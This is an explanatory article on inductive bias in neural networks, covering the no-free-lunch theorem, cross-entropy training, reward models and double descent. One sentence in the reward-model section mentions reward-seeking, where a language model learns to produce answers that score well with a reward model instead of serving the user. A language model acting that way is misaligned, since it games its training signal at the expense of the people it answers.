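# Model and algorithm bias in large neural networks

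## What does "bias" mean in a learning system, and where can it enter?

Model bias and algorithm bias both affect how a trained neural network responds to new inputs. Model bias comes from how engineers build the network, and algorithm bias comes from how they train it. Both matter because the training data alone never determine how the network should respond to an input they don't include.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It is made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by weights w₁, …, wₙ, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function σ to the sum, so its output is σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become inputs to later layers. The way the neurons are connected is the network's architecture. The weights and constants are its parameters,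 and the large language models behind chatbots have billions of them.

Training sets these numbers. Engineers start with random values and feed the network examples with known answers, such as photographs labeled with the name of the animal in each. A formula measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the right answers as a single number, the loss. Gradient descent then lowers the loss. For each parameter, the computer uses calculus to find the slope of the loss, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. It moves each parameter a small step downhill and repeats the process. In symbols, w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L collects the slopes and η sets the size of the step.

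A low loss on the training examples proves little, since the network may have memorised them. Engineers therefore test it on examples held back from training, and the share it gets wrong is its test error. A network generalises if it does well on inputs from outside its training data.

### Four meanings of one word

The constant b in the formula above is also called a "bias". It shifts the point at which a neuron responds and is distinct from model or algorithm bias.

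In statistics, bias is the gap between the average of an estimate over many repeated samples and the true value. A bathroom scale that reads a kilo too heavy every morning is biased in this sense, even though its readings are consistent. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, use "statistical bias" more broadly to cover nearly any mathematical mismatch between a model and the world, including outdated data.

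In courts and newspapers, bias usually means unfair treatment of people, often under the label "algorithmic bias". That label is easily confused with the technical term "algorithm bias", which refers to the built-in leanings of a learning method and has little to do with unfair treatment. Parraga, More and colleagues (2022) say in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* that these leanings seldom cause fairness problems, though they can.

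Those built-in leanings are called inductive bias, which is what "bias" means from here on. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner settle on one generalisation over another when both fit the training data equally well. The term does not imply fault. Emory and Grossman illustrate this with two identical dice, both weighted to land on six but used differently. A gambler cheats with one, and the other belongs to pupils whose teacher has openly promised better grades for sixes.

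### Why a learner needs a bias

The definition goes back to a 1980 technical report by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. He counted as bias anything that leads a learner to pick one rule rather than another, apart from how well the rules match the training examples. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) adopted and broadened this definition. Mitchell also argued that a learner without bias cannot generalise. The review *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) restates his result as the claim that no learning algorithm can do better than memorisation without bias.

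An example about bowls of oatmeal, from *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021), shows why. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, and these three properties determine whether it is tasty. Three yes-or-no inputs make 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind may be tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which bowls are tasty. Suppose a learner is given the results below for five kinds (1 means yes) and must predict the other three.

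| Hot | Bright | Reeking | Tasty? | Rule "hot" | Rule "hot and dull" | Rule "hot, or bright and reeking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | unknown | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three rules in the table match the five tasted bowls. So do five others, because there are 2³ = 8 ways to fill in the three unknown rows. A learner with no bias has to keep all eight rules and treat them alike. For the cold, bright, reeking bowl, four of the rules give "tasty" and four give "not tasty". They also split evenly on each of the other two untasted bowls. Dietterich observed in *Machine Learning*, a 1990 review, that knowing a function's value at one point gives a learner no information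 about its value anywhere else.

Guessing does not help either. Whatever three answers the learner gives, one of the eight rules matches all three, three rules match two, three match one, and one matches none. Averaged over the eight rules, the learner gets 1.5 of the 3 answers right, the same as the expected score from flipping a coin.

### The no-free-lunch theorem and the reply to it

That count is the same whichever five bowls the learner tasted and however they turned out. Averaged over all 256 rules, every learner gets half of the untasted bowls right. This is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (1996) proved the general version, which concerns error on inputs outside the training set, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. For any two learning algorithms, there are "as many" target functions on which the first has the lower expected error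 as there are on which the second does, at least when the loss counts mistakes. Even cross-validation, the standard practice of trying several algorithms on held-out examples and keeping the best, does no better on Wolpert's average than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst.

People often cite the theorem to support the claim that no single model is best at everything. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) objects that the theorem's content is closer to "You can't learn from data without making assumptions". But the popular claim is defensible in the form Sterkenburg and Grünwald give it: every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This version doesn't require averaging over all possible rules.

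The weak point is the averaging. Weighting all 256 rules equally assumes that the next kind of bowl is still a coin toss, however many the learner has tasted. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert needs to justify it.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how far real data are from random. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. One line of code can print a million zeros, but a million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list itself. Patternless strings are far more common than the others. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. If the world's rules were picked uniformly at random, they would therefore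 almost always have no pattern.

Real labels do have patterns. A trained network that gives high probability to the right labels can be used to compress them, so Goldblum and colleagues added up the bits needed to encode the labels with the network's help and the bits needed to store the network. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. They also turned tables of data, such as one on airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relation to each other, so a bias that suits photographs can also suit very different problems.

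Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already answered arguments of this kind. He writes that he never recommended the uniform distribution, which is a tool for comparing algorithms. The world's non-uniformity does not by itself justify any particular algorithm, because performance depends on how well the algorithm matches the problems that occur. In his view, someone who appeals to low complexity has assumed a distribution over problems rather than derived one.

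He seems to be right about the logic, but Goldblum and colleagues can accept the point without losing much. Their compression results are measurements of datasets that people have already collected, and expecting the next dataset to resemble them is itself an induction. The theorem's lesson for anyone who builds networks is then fairly mild. A network must have some bias, and only experience can show whether that bias suits the problems at hand.

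### Hard limits and soft preferences

Dietterich distinguished two forms of bias. A restriction bias is a hard limit on which functions the learner can represent. Suppose the oatmeal learner can only represent rules that join conditions with "and". There are 3³ = 27 such rules, since each of the three inputs can appear plain, appear negated or be left out. Only "hot" and "hot and dull" fit the five tasted bowls. Both rules classify the untasted cold, bright, reeking bowl as unpleasant, so the learner now has a definite answer for it, entirely because of the restriction. If that bowl turns out to be tasty, none of the 27 rules fits all six bowls, and tasting more bowls won't change that.

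A preference bias ranks functions but leaves all of them available. A learner that tries rules with fewer conditions first would also settle on "hot". If something that wasn't hot turned out to be tasty, the learner could move on to a longer rule, such as "hot, or bright and reeking".

A learner can have both a restriction bias and a preference bias. In lecture notes, Riddle (1999) describes a program that can represent only linear functions, which is a restriction. Its method of tuning the coefficients adds a preference.

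Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that restrictions on neural networks are unnecessary and often harmful. His standard example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Engineers can turn a network in which every neuron connects to every input into a convolutional one by deleting most of the connections and forcing many of the rest to share the same weight. The soft alternative keeps all the connections and adds a penalty to the loss that grows as the weights depart from the convolutional pattern. Wilson reports that a more practical version of this idea often performed as well as the hard constraint when the data had an exact symmetry, and clearly outperformed it when the symmetry was only approximate.

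Wilson makes the same point with curve fitting. A polynomial of degree 15 can fit almost any set of points. With a penalty that rises with the power of x, it will fit a straight line to points that lie on a line, but can still fit a curve when the data follow one. In Wilson's tests on three problems, this penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the amount of data.

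In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics about language models and linguistics, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that hard limits matter less in very large networks than the soft constraints inside those limits. Two of the critics, Rawski and Heinz, doubt that the contrast makes sense, since every learner can learn only functions that a computer can compute. Futrell and Mahowald accept that all learners have this limit but call the point trivial. Their reply seems fair as far as it goes, because a limit that all learners share cannot explain why they generalise differently.

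### Model, algorithm and data

Gordon and desJardins distinguished two sources of bias. Representational bias defines the set of hypotheses a learner can consider, and procedural or "algorithmic" bias determines the order in which it searches them. They added that the two may reinforce each other or conflict, and that hardly anyone had studied how they interact.

The modern distinction between model bias and algorithm bias descends from theirs. Model bias is the inductive bias that comes from a network's architecture and the distribution of its starting weights. Algorithm bias is the inductive bias that comes from the training procedure, such as gradient descent with a given step size and stopping point. As Wilson notes, an architecture can create soft preferences among the functions it can represent. In large networks, model bias therefore includes preference as well as restriction, whereas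 for the programs of 1995 it was roughly accurate to equate model bias with restriction and algorithm bias with preference.

Data bias is a gap between the training data and the world, or between the data and the behaviour engineers want. Gordon and desJardins describe a learner that has seen a small blue cube, which stays on a table, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. Colour and shape explain these two examples equally well. If blue spheres are common in the world, their absence from the examples is a data bias. A preference for colour over shape is an inductive bias, and it leads the learner to predict wrongly that a blue sphere will stay on the table.

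Authors distinguish the model from the algorithm in different ways. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* locates a network's inductive bias in its architecture. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also starts from the architecture but allows that learning algorithms may have their own biases. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) treats "inductive" and "implicit" bias as synonyms, then turns to the implicit bias of optimisation, the usual name for algorithm bias in theoretical work. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) separately lists the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into steps), the stopping procedure, the penalties and the loss function.

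The starting weights are the hardest item to classify. Engineers choose a distribution, often a bell curve of some width, and the computer draws the initial values from it. There is good reason to count this distribution as part of the model because, together with the architecture, it fixes how probable each function is before training. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random weights already favour simple sequences. But gradient descent also starts from these weights, and its starting point affects its result. Changing the width of the bell curve can therefore alter both the probabilities before training and the path training takes, and an experiment that compares only the finished networks cannot separate the two effects.

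## What does a purely numerical training objective leave undecided?

Model and algorithm bias can only settle what the loss leaves open. For a language model, that turns out to be a great deal.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens and gives each kind of token an identity number. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, engineers adjust the weights so that the tokens that really do come next in a huge body of text get high probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy:

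L(w) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_w(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁, …, x_T are the tokens of the text, and p_w is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token given probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and one given probability ½ adds 0.69 nats.

Suppose that after "the nurse said that", the training text continues with "she" seven times and "he" three times. If the network gives "she" probability p and "he" probability 1 − p, its average loss on these ten cases is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). The slope is zero where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = 0.7.

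| Probability of "she" | Probability of "he" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 |

No prediction from these four words alone can have an average loss below 0.61 nats, the entropy of the continuations. The excess over this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0.08 nats for a prediction of an even split.

An engineer who wanted the network to be accurate would care who the nurse in each sentence was. One who wanted it to treat men and women alike might prefer the even split, even though it adds 0.08 nats to the loss. The formula includes neither aim, only the probabilities of tokens. If all three instances of "he" were typing errors, the prediction with the lowest loss would still be 0.7 and 0.3.

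Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that pretraining gives a model no basis for telling apart facts like these about nurses: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means. The other two merely happen to be true, and it would be objectionable to use the last one to guess which guest at a party is the nurse.

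The training loss doesn't seem to distinguish the association of nurses with women from their association with healthcare. A model may still learn the difference from its training text, because people write about male nurses without treating the idea as contradictory, and they rarely write about nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare. But the loss falls whenever a regularity improves prediction, whether or not anyone would approve of relying on it.

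### Shuffling the vocabulary

The loss contains no meanings, so any built-in preference for one word over another would have to come from the architecture or the optimiser. A symmetry argument suggests that neither can supply one.

Say "he" is token 340 and "she" is token 512, and someone shuffles all the identity numbers before training. The network uses these numbers only to look up weights. Each token has one list of weights for when it appears in the input, called its embedding, and another for computing its probability as output. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, gives the first step of the argument as a lemma. If both lists move along with the numbers, every probability stays exactly the same, and therefore so does the loss. (Sahasrabudhe also argues that the loss is blind to whether text runs forwards or backwards. This is less convincing,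 because the proof also reverses the direction in which the network reads, which largely undoes the reversal.)

The computer normally draws each token's starting weights independently from the same distribution, so shuffling them among tokens gives a set exactly as likely as the original.

For the optimiser, shuffling the weights and then taking a training step has to give the same result as taking the step and then shuffling. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples, and for Adam, which also rescales the step for each weight separately. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) gives a formal definition that covers the whole of training. Relabelling the inputs, training, and then undoing the relabelling must give the same distribution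 of trained networks as training on the original inputs. The paper proves this property for fully connected networks, and *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves it for networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face.

Extending these results to a full-size language model requires a small inference. If engineers trained many copies of a model from different random starting weights, on text that uses "he" and "she" in perfectly matching ways, some copies might lean towards "he" by chance, but just as many would lean towards "she". A systematic preference for one word must therefore come from the data or the tokeniser. This argument would fail if the engineers chose the starting weights for some tokens by hand.

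The symmetry is limited because shuffling token numbers leaves much of a language's structure intact. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) describes an invented language, Fake-English, made by adding 2,048 to the ID of every English token. It keeps the grammar, word frequencies and word order of English. A network can therefore still favour frequent tokens, nearby words or simple patterns without breaking the symmetry.

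Such preferences affect some meanings more than others. Suppose that farriers, who shoe horses, appear only a handful of times in the training text and are mostly women there, while the text has thousands of blacksmiths, carpenters and plumbers, nearly all of them men. A network biased towards one simple rule for all manual trades will predict "he" for farriers too. This happens because farriers are rare in the text and the network favours a simple rule, even though nothing in its architecture or optimiser refers to farriers or to men.

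Tokenisers can also have uneven effects. A common first name may be a single token while a rarer one is split into three, which the network has to piece together. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examined this using 5,748 American first names, comparing them by race or ethnicity, gender, frequency and number of tokens. Data affect both the network's training and the tokeniser itself, since standard tokenisers keep a string whole only if it is frequent enough in the text used to build them.

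### Equal loss, different behaviour

Even with the data and the tokeniser fixed, networks with the same loss can behave differently. Cross-entropy is an average over the training text, so a context that never occurs contributes nothing to it, and a rare one contributes almost nothing. If a certain kind of question accounts for one prediction in a million, a network that gives the right answer a probability of 1% has an average loss only 0.0000046 nats higher than one that gives it 99%. Inductive bias largely determines which of the two networks training produces. An example is the tendency of gradient descent, in some simple models, to find the solution with the smallest weights.

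Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) proved in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when only one is capable of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They started from an idealised model with this ability and changed it only on prompts made of many worked examples, where they made the second most likely answer the most likely one. The altered model fails at in-context learning, but the KL divergence can stay small because such prompts become exponentially rarer as they get longer.

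Three teams have also trained networks with nearly equal loss but very different abilities, one of them at a more realistic scale. The table gives their main results.

| Experiment | Training | Loss (nats) | Score on a further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ordinary | 3.204 | 49.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | sabotaged | 3.206 | 42.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | none (lookup table) | 3.196 | 39.7% |
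| Reizinger and colleagues | ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Reizinger and colleagues | with harmful extra examples | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Reizinger and colleagues | with helpful extra examples | 0.0199 | 83% |
| Chen and colleagues | ordinary | 1.606 | 44% |
| Chen and colleagues | Nexus | 1.602 | 59% |

The earliest of these is from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022). The team generated artificial text from a known grammar so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. Their networks filled in hidden tokens rather than predicting the next one, but used the same kind of loss. They trained one network of 235 million parameters in the ordinary way and another with an added objective meant to make it less useful for later tasks. They then froze both and trained a simple classifier to identify a hidden grammatical category from each network's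 internal activity. The lookup table in the third row, which came last despite predicting perfectly, is an imaginary network whose internal activity is the list of correct probabilities.

Nobody sabotages a language model in practice, so that comparison shows only that bad solutions with good loss exist. Two other findings by Liu and colleagues are more informative because they involve ordinary training. Accuracy on the later tasks kept rising after the loss had levelled off. Larger networks also did 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points better, depending on the dataset, than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

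Liu and colleagues linked these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights shift slightly. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports more mixed results for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Flatter networks kept more of their general ability, but sharper ones scored higher on the task they had been fine-tuned for.

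Reizinger and colleagues used an even simpler language, with strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Every string follows two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. They trained small Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, then gave them prompts such as abaa that break the second rule. These prompts never occur in the training text, so the ordinary loss doesn't depend on what the network writes after them. They tested whether the network would still complete the strings with equal numbers of a's and b's.

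The networks in the other two conditions also trained on broken prompts, with either wrong or right continuations. Because those prompts are extra data, comparing the three conditions doesn't isolate model or algorithm bias. The ordinary networks are more informative because they had seen no broken prompts. They still evened up the letters 43.7% of the time on average over 20 random seeds, with individual runs ranging from 34% to 63%, and the team attributes this to inductive bias. Neptune's *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization [Paper Reflection]* (2025) describes the team's follow-up work with several other architectures. Most of those models also kept to the unbroken rule, although none of the architectures was designed to do so.

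Experiments on toy languages don't show whether any of this matters for realistic models. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models with about three billion parameters each on the same mixture of real text. One model in each pair used AdamW, a standard version of Adam, and the other used AdamW with a change called Nexus. Nexus takes several small trial steps on successive batches of text, then passes the total movement to AdamW as if it were a single slope. This favours weights at which training on different kinds of text would change the model in similar ways. The losses differed by 0.004 nats, but the Nexus model scored 15 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

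Since the architecture and the data were the same, the difference is a case of algorithm bias. But the Nexus model's gain on GSM8K was its largest on the eight tests. Its average gain was 3.2 points, and it did 3.2 points worse on one set of hard science questions. Its loss on a separate collection of text was also 0.012 nats lower, so that loss did reflect some of the difference.

A model with a higher pretraining loss can still do better on later tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In one group of billion-parameter models, tripling the usual setting raised the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Architecture can have a similar effect. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a network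 of 64 wide layers with one of 256 narrow layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The shallower network had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on later tasks.

The loss is still a decent guide in general. Han and colleagues found that lower loss tended to go with better results after fine-tuning. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained on altered copies of the text had lower loss and higher average accuracy than the baseline, although the ranking by loss didn't match the ranking by accuracy. The loss seems reliable for large differences but much less so for small ones.

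### Turning judgements into numbers

Engineers who want accurate or polite answers have to turn that wish into a number too. In the usual method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single score r for each answer. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

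P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training lowers the average of −log P for the choices people made, which is cross-entropy again. If seven people in ten prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's score is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, above the other score. That minimum is 0.61 nats, the same as in the nurse example. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it.

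The formula for training a reward model uses people's choices between answers but not their reasons. People who preferred answer A may have checked its facts or merely liked its confident tone. If someone swapped all the labels, the same procedure would train the reward model to rank answers in the opposite order. The score therefore gets its meaning from the choices in the training data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it represents whatever aspects of the answers the judges were using, on the kinds of answers they saw. The language model is then trained to raise this score, and may learn to produce answers that score well rather than answers that serve the user, a tendency known as reward-seeking.

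The comparisons also leave much undecided. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that reward models diverged on answers unlike those in their training data. Two reward models whose underlying language models were pretrained with different random seeds chose different answers as the best of sixteen more than half the time. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Their scores reflected systematically different values, even when the researchers controlled the source and quantity of the preference data. The same differences were present in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to words before any reward training.

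## Does making a network larger remove the model's own bias?

A small network can represent only a few kinds of function, so its architecture affects what it learns. A network with billions of parameters can represent almost any function. Classical statistics predicts that the data will largely determine what such a network learns, but also that the network will do badly on new inputs.

### Bias, variance and noise

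Suppose the right answers follow a rule f plus random noise, so that y = f(x) + ε, where ε averages zero and has variance σ². Engineers draw a random training set, train a model f̂ on it and test it on a new input x. Averaged over many training sets and over the noise, the squared error is:

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²] + σ²

The first term is the squared statistical bias, which measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next. The last is the noise, which no model can remove.

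The table compares two imaginary models at an input where f(x) = 10 and σ² = 1. Each row gives a model's predictions after training on three different samples.

| Model | Predictions | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 7, 8, 9 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 5.67 |
| Flexible | 6, 10, 14 | 0 | 10.67 | 1 | 11.67 |

The flexible model is right on average but has the larger error, because its predictions vary with the random details of each sample. In the classical view, adding parameters lowers test error at first, as bias falls, then raises it once variance grows faster than bias falls, which produces a U-shaped curve. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, quote a textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

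Adding parameters can bring a network's statistical bias close to zero while leaving it with a strong inductive bias, meaning a preference for some of the functions that fit the data over others. If that preference suits the problem, the variance can be low too, which is why Wilson calls the word "trade-off" a misnomer.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much large networks can memorise. They took the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which are sorted into ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. The random labels had no connection to the pictures, so a network could get them right only by memorising them.

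The table gives results without regularisers, which are techniques for reducing overfitting, such as weight decay or randomly cropping the images. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, tested here in reduced versions.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 100% | 85.75% |
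| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 100% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 100% | 50.51% |

After training on random labels, every network scored about 10% on the test images, the same as guessing. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. The networks also fitted images of random noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a full-size Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

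Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d input numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 images, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights. All four networks have at least ten times as many.

The restriction bias is therefore nearly gone, at least for these training images. A network that can fit any labels on 50,000 images may still be unable to represent every function of every possible image. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if these networks generalised because they could represent only a few simple functions, they would have failed to fit the random labels.

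But the same networks generalised when trained on the true labels, some much better than others. AlexNet and the fully connected networks used the same optimiser and learning rate, and all fitted the true labels perfectly. AlexNet still scored about 24 percentage points higher on the test images than the better of the two fully connected networks. Neither the data nor the training recipe can account for that gap, so it is a fairly direct measurement of model bias in networks with almost no hard limit on what they can fit. Regularisers made less difference. Inception reached 89.05% with both cropping and weight decay, about three points more than without them.

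### Double descent

The random-label experiment compared networks that were all large enough to memorise their data. Belkin and colleagues studied networks ranging from too small to much larger than necessary. Their simplest case was a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training sets only the output weights. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied N, the number of neurons in the first layer.

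For small N, the test error followed the classical U-shaped curve. It peaked at N = 10,000, the interpolation threshold, where the network could only just fit every training example and its predictions were worthless. With still more neurons, the test error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U. The pattern is called double descent because the error falls twice.

Fitting a straight line, which has two parameters, shows why the peak occurs. Suppose the true rule is y = x, and someone measures 0.9 at x = 1 and 1.2 at x = 1.1. Each measurement is off by only 0.1, but the line through both points has a slope of 3 and predicts 6.9 at x = 3. With twenty measurements, the best line would miss most of the points slightly, and the errors would largely cancel. With many more parameters than measurements, countless curves pass through the original two points, and an algorithm that favors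 gentle curves can select one closer to the true rule.

Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent in the same way. Beyond the threshold, their procedure chose the exact fit with the smallest weights, as gradient descent also does in some simple models. Adding neurons gave it a larger set of exact fits to choose from, including smoother ones with smaller weights.

They found a similar curve when they trained both layers on 4,000 digits. The threshold was then about 40,000 parameters (4,000 examples times ten outputs), or roughly 50 hidden neurons. They also reported double descent for decision trees, but this evidence is weaker because they enlarged a single tree until it fitted the data and then switched to averaging several trees, which tends to improve predictions anyway.

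Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended the finding to modern image networks and Transformers. Instead of counting parameters, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n examples ≤ ε }

"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective model complexity (EMC) as the largest number of training examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε. The paper sets ε to 0.1 and acknowledges that this choice has no principled basis. It hypothesizes that raising the EMC lowers the test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise the test error when the two are close.

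Effective model complexity (EMC) depends on the training algorithm as well as the architecture, and longer training raises it. The test error of a single large network can therefore fall, rise to a peak and fall again during one training run. Adding data can also increase test error, by moving a network back towards the interpolation threshold. "Deep Double Descent" found that some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

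The effect was strongest when the team deliberately mislabelled some examples. Without mislabelling, the peak on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau, but a peak remained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories.

Double descent is older than the 2019 papers suggested. Wilson traces it to 1989 work by Opper and colleagues and shows it in a simple linear model. Later work has shown that the second descent does not always give better results than the first. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), larger networks trained on 40,000 particle jets never regained the accuracy of the best smaller ones. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same for image generators that learn to remove noise. As those models grew, bias fell and variance rose, as classical theory predicts, but after the peak the test loss settled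 above its first minimum.

Ordinary engineering practice can also hide double descent. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes it as appearing without regularisation or early stopping (ending training once the error on held-out examples stops improving). According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

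### Does size weaken the preference or strengthen it?

These results could mean that size removes bias. The best argument for this comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. With enough data, the prior hardly matters unless it rules out some hypotheses. If very large networks rule out almost nothing and train on enormous datasets, their built-in preferences should hardly matter either.

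In *Inductive biases stick around*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) calls it a myth that making a network larger removes the model's own bias. Past the interpolation threshold, all the networks have zero training error, so fit to the training data can't separate them. Any further improvement must come from the biases of the architecture and the training procedure. Hubinger infers that if gradient descent roughly favours simplicity, larger networks that fit the data exactly are simpler than smaller ones that do. On this account, inductive bias matters least at the threshold, where there are very few networks that fit the data to choose between.

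In a comment on Hubinger's post, samsamoa pointed out that the peak disappears with early stopping, and argued that size and better inductive bias both improve performance smoothly at every scale. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the peak but maintained that bigger models have better inductive biases. His position seems right, because the claim about bias doesn't depend on a sudden change at the threshold.

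Rohin Shah doubted that double descent happens in most realistic settings, and was more inclined to find it strange than to accept that larger models are simpler. Shah also distinguished the effect of more data from the effect of a larger model, which the first reading conflates. More data should make inductive bias matter less if the model's size is fixed, but a larger model should make it matter more if the data are fixed, because more functions fit and there are no extra data to rule any out. The Bayesian argument is about the amount of data, so it gives no reason to expect extra parameters to weaken a bias.

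*Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) shows that double descent can also occur in Bayesian estimators, which average over hypotheses instead of picking one by gradient descent. Double descent therefore isn't purely a product of gradient descent.

John Maxwell objected that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave is short to describe but isn't smooth. The smallest-weights explanation of double descent is about something like smoothness, so it doesn't establish that larger networks learn functions with shorter descriptions. Small weights also aren't a reliable sign of good generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of digits before fitting a linear model, the norm of its weights rose from about 220 to 390, yet the test error halved.

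Wilson argues that large networks have a preference bias, which he calls a "soft inductive bias", towards functions with short descriptions. He compares them to the penalised polynomial in his curve-fitting tests, which at degree 150 fits pure noise exactly but still fits structured data with sensible curves. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks.

An old theorem, which Wilson calls the countable hypothesis bound, shows why a preference can do the work of a restriction. For error rates, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

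R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

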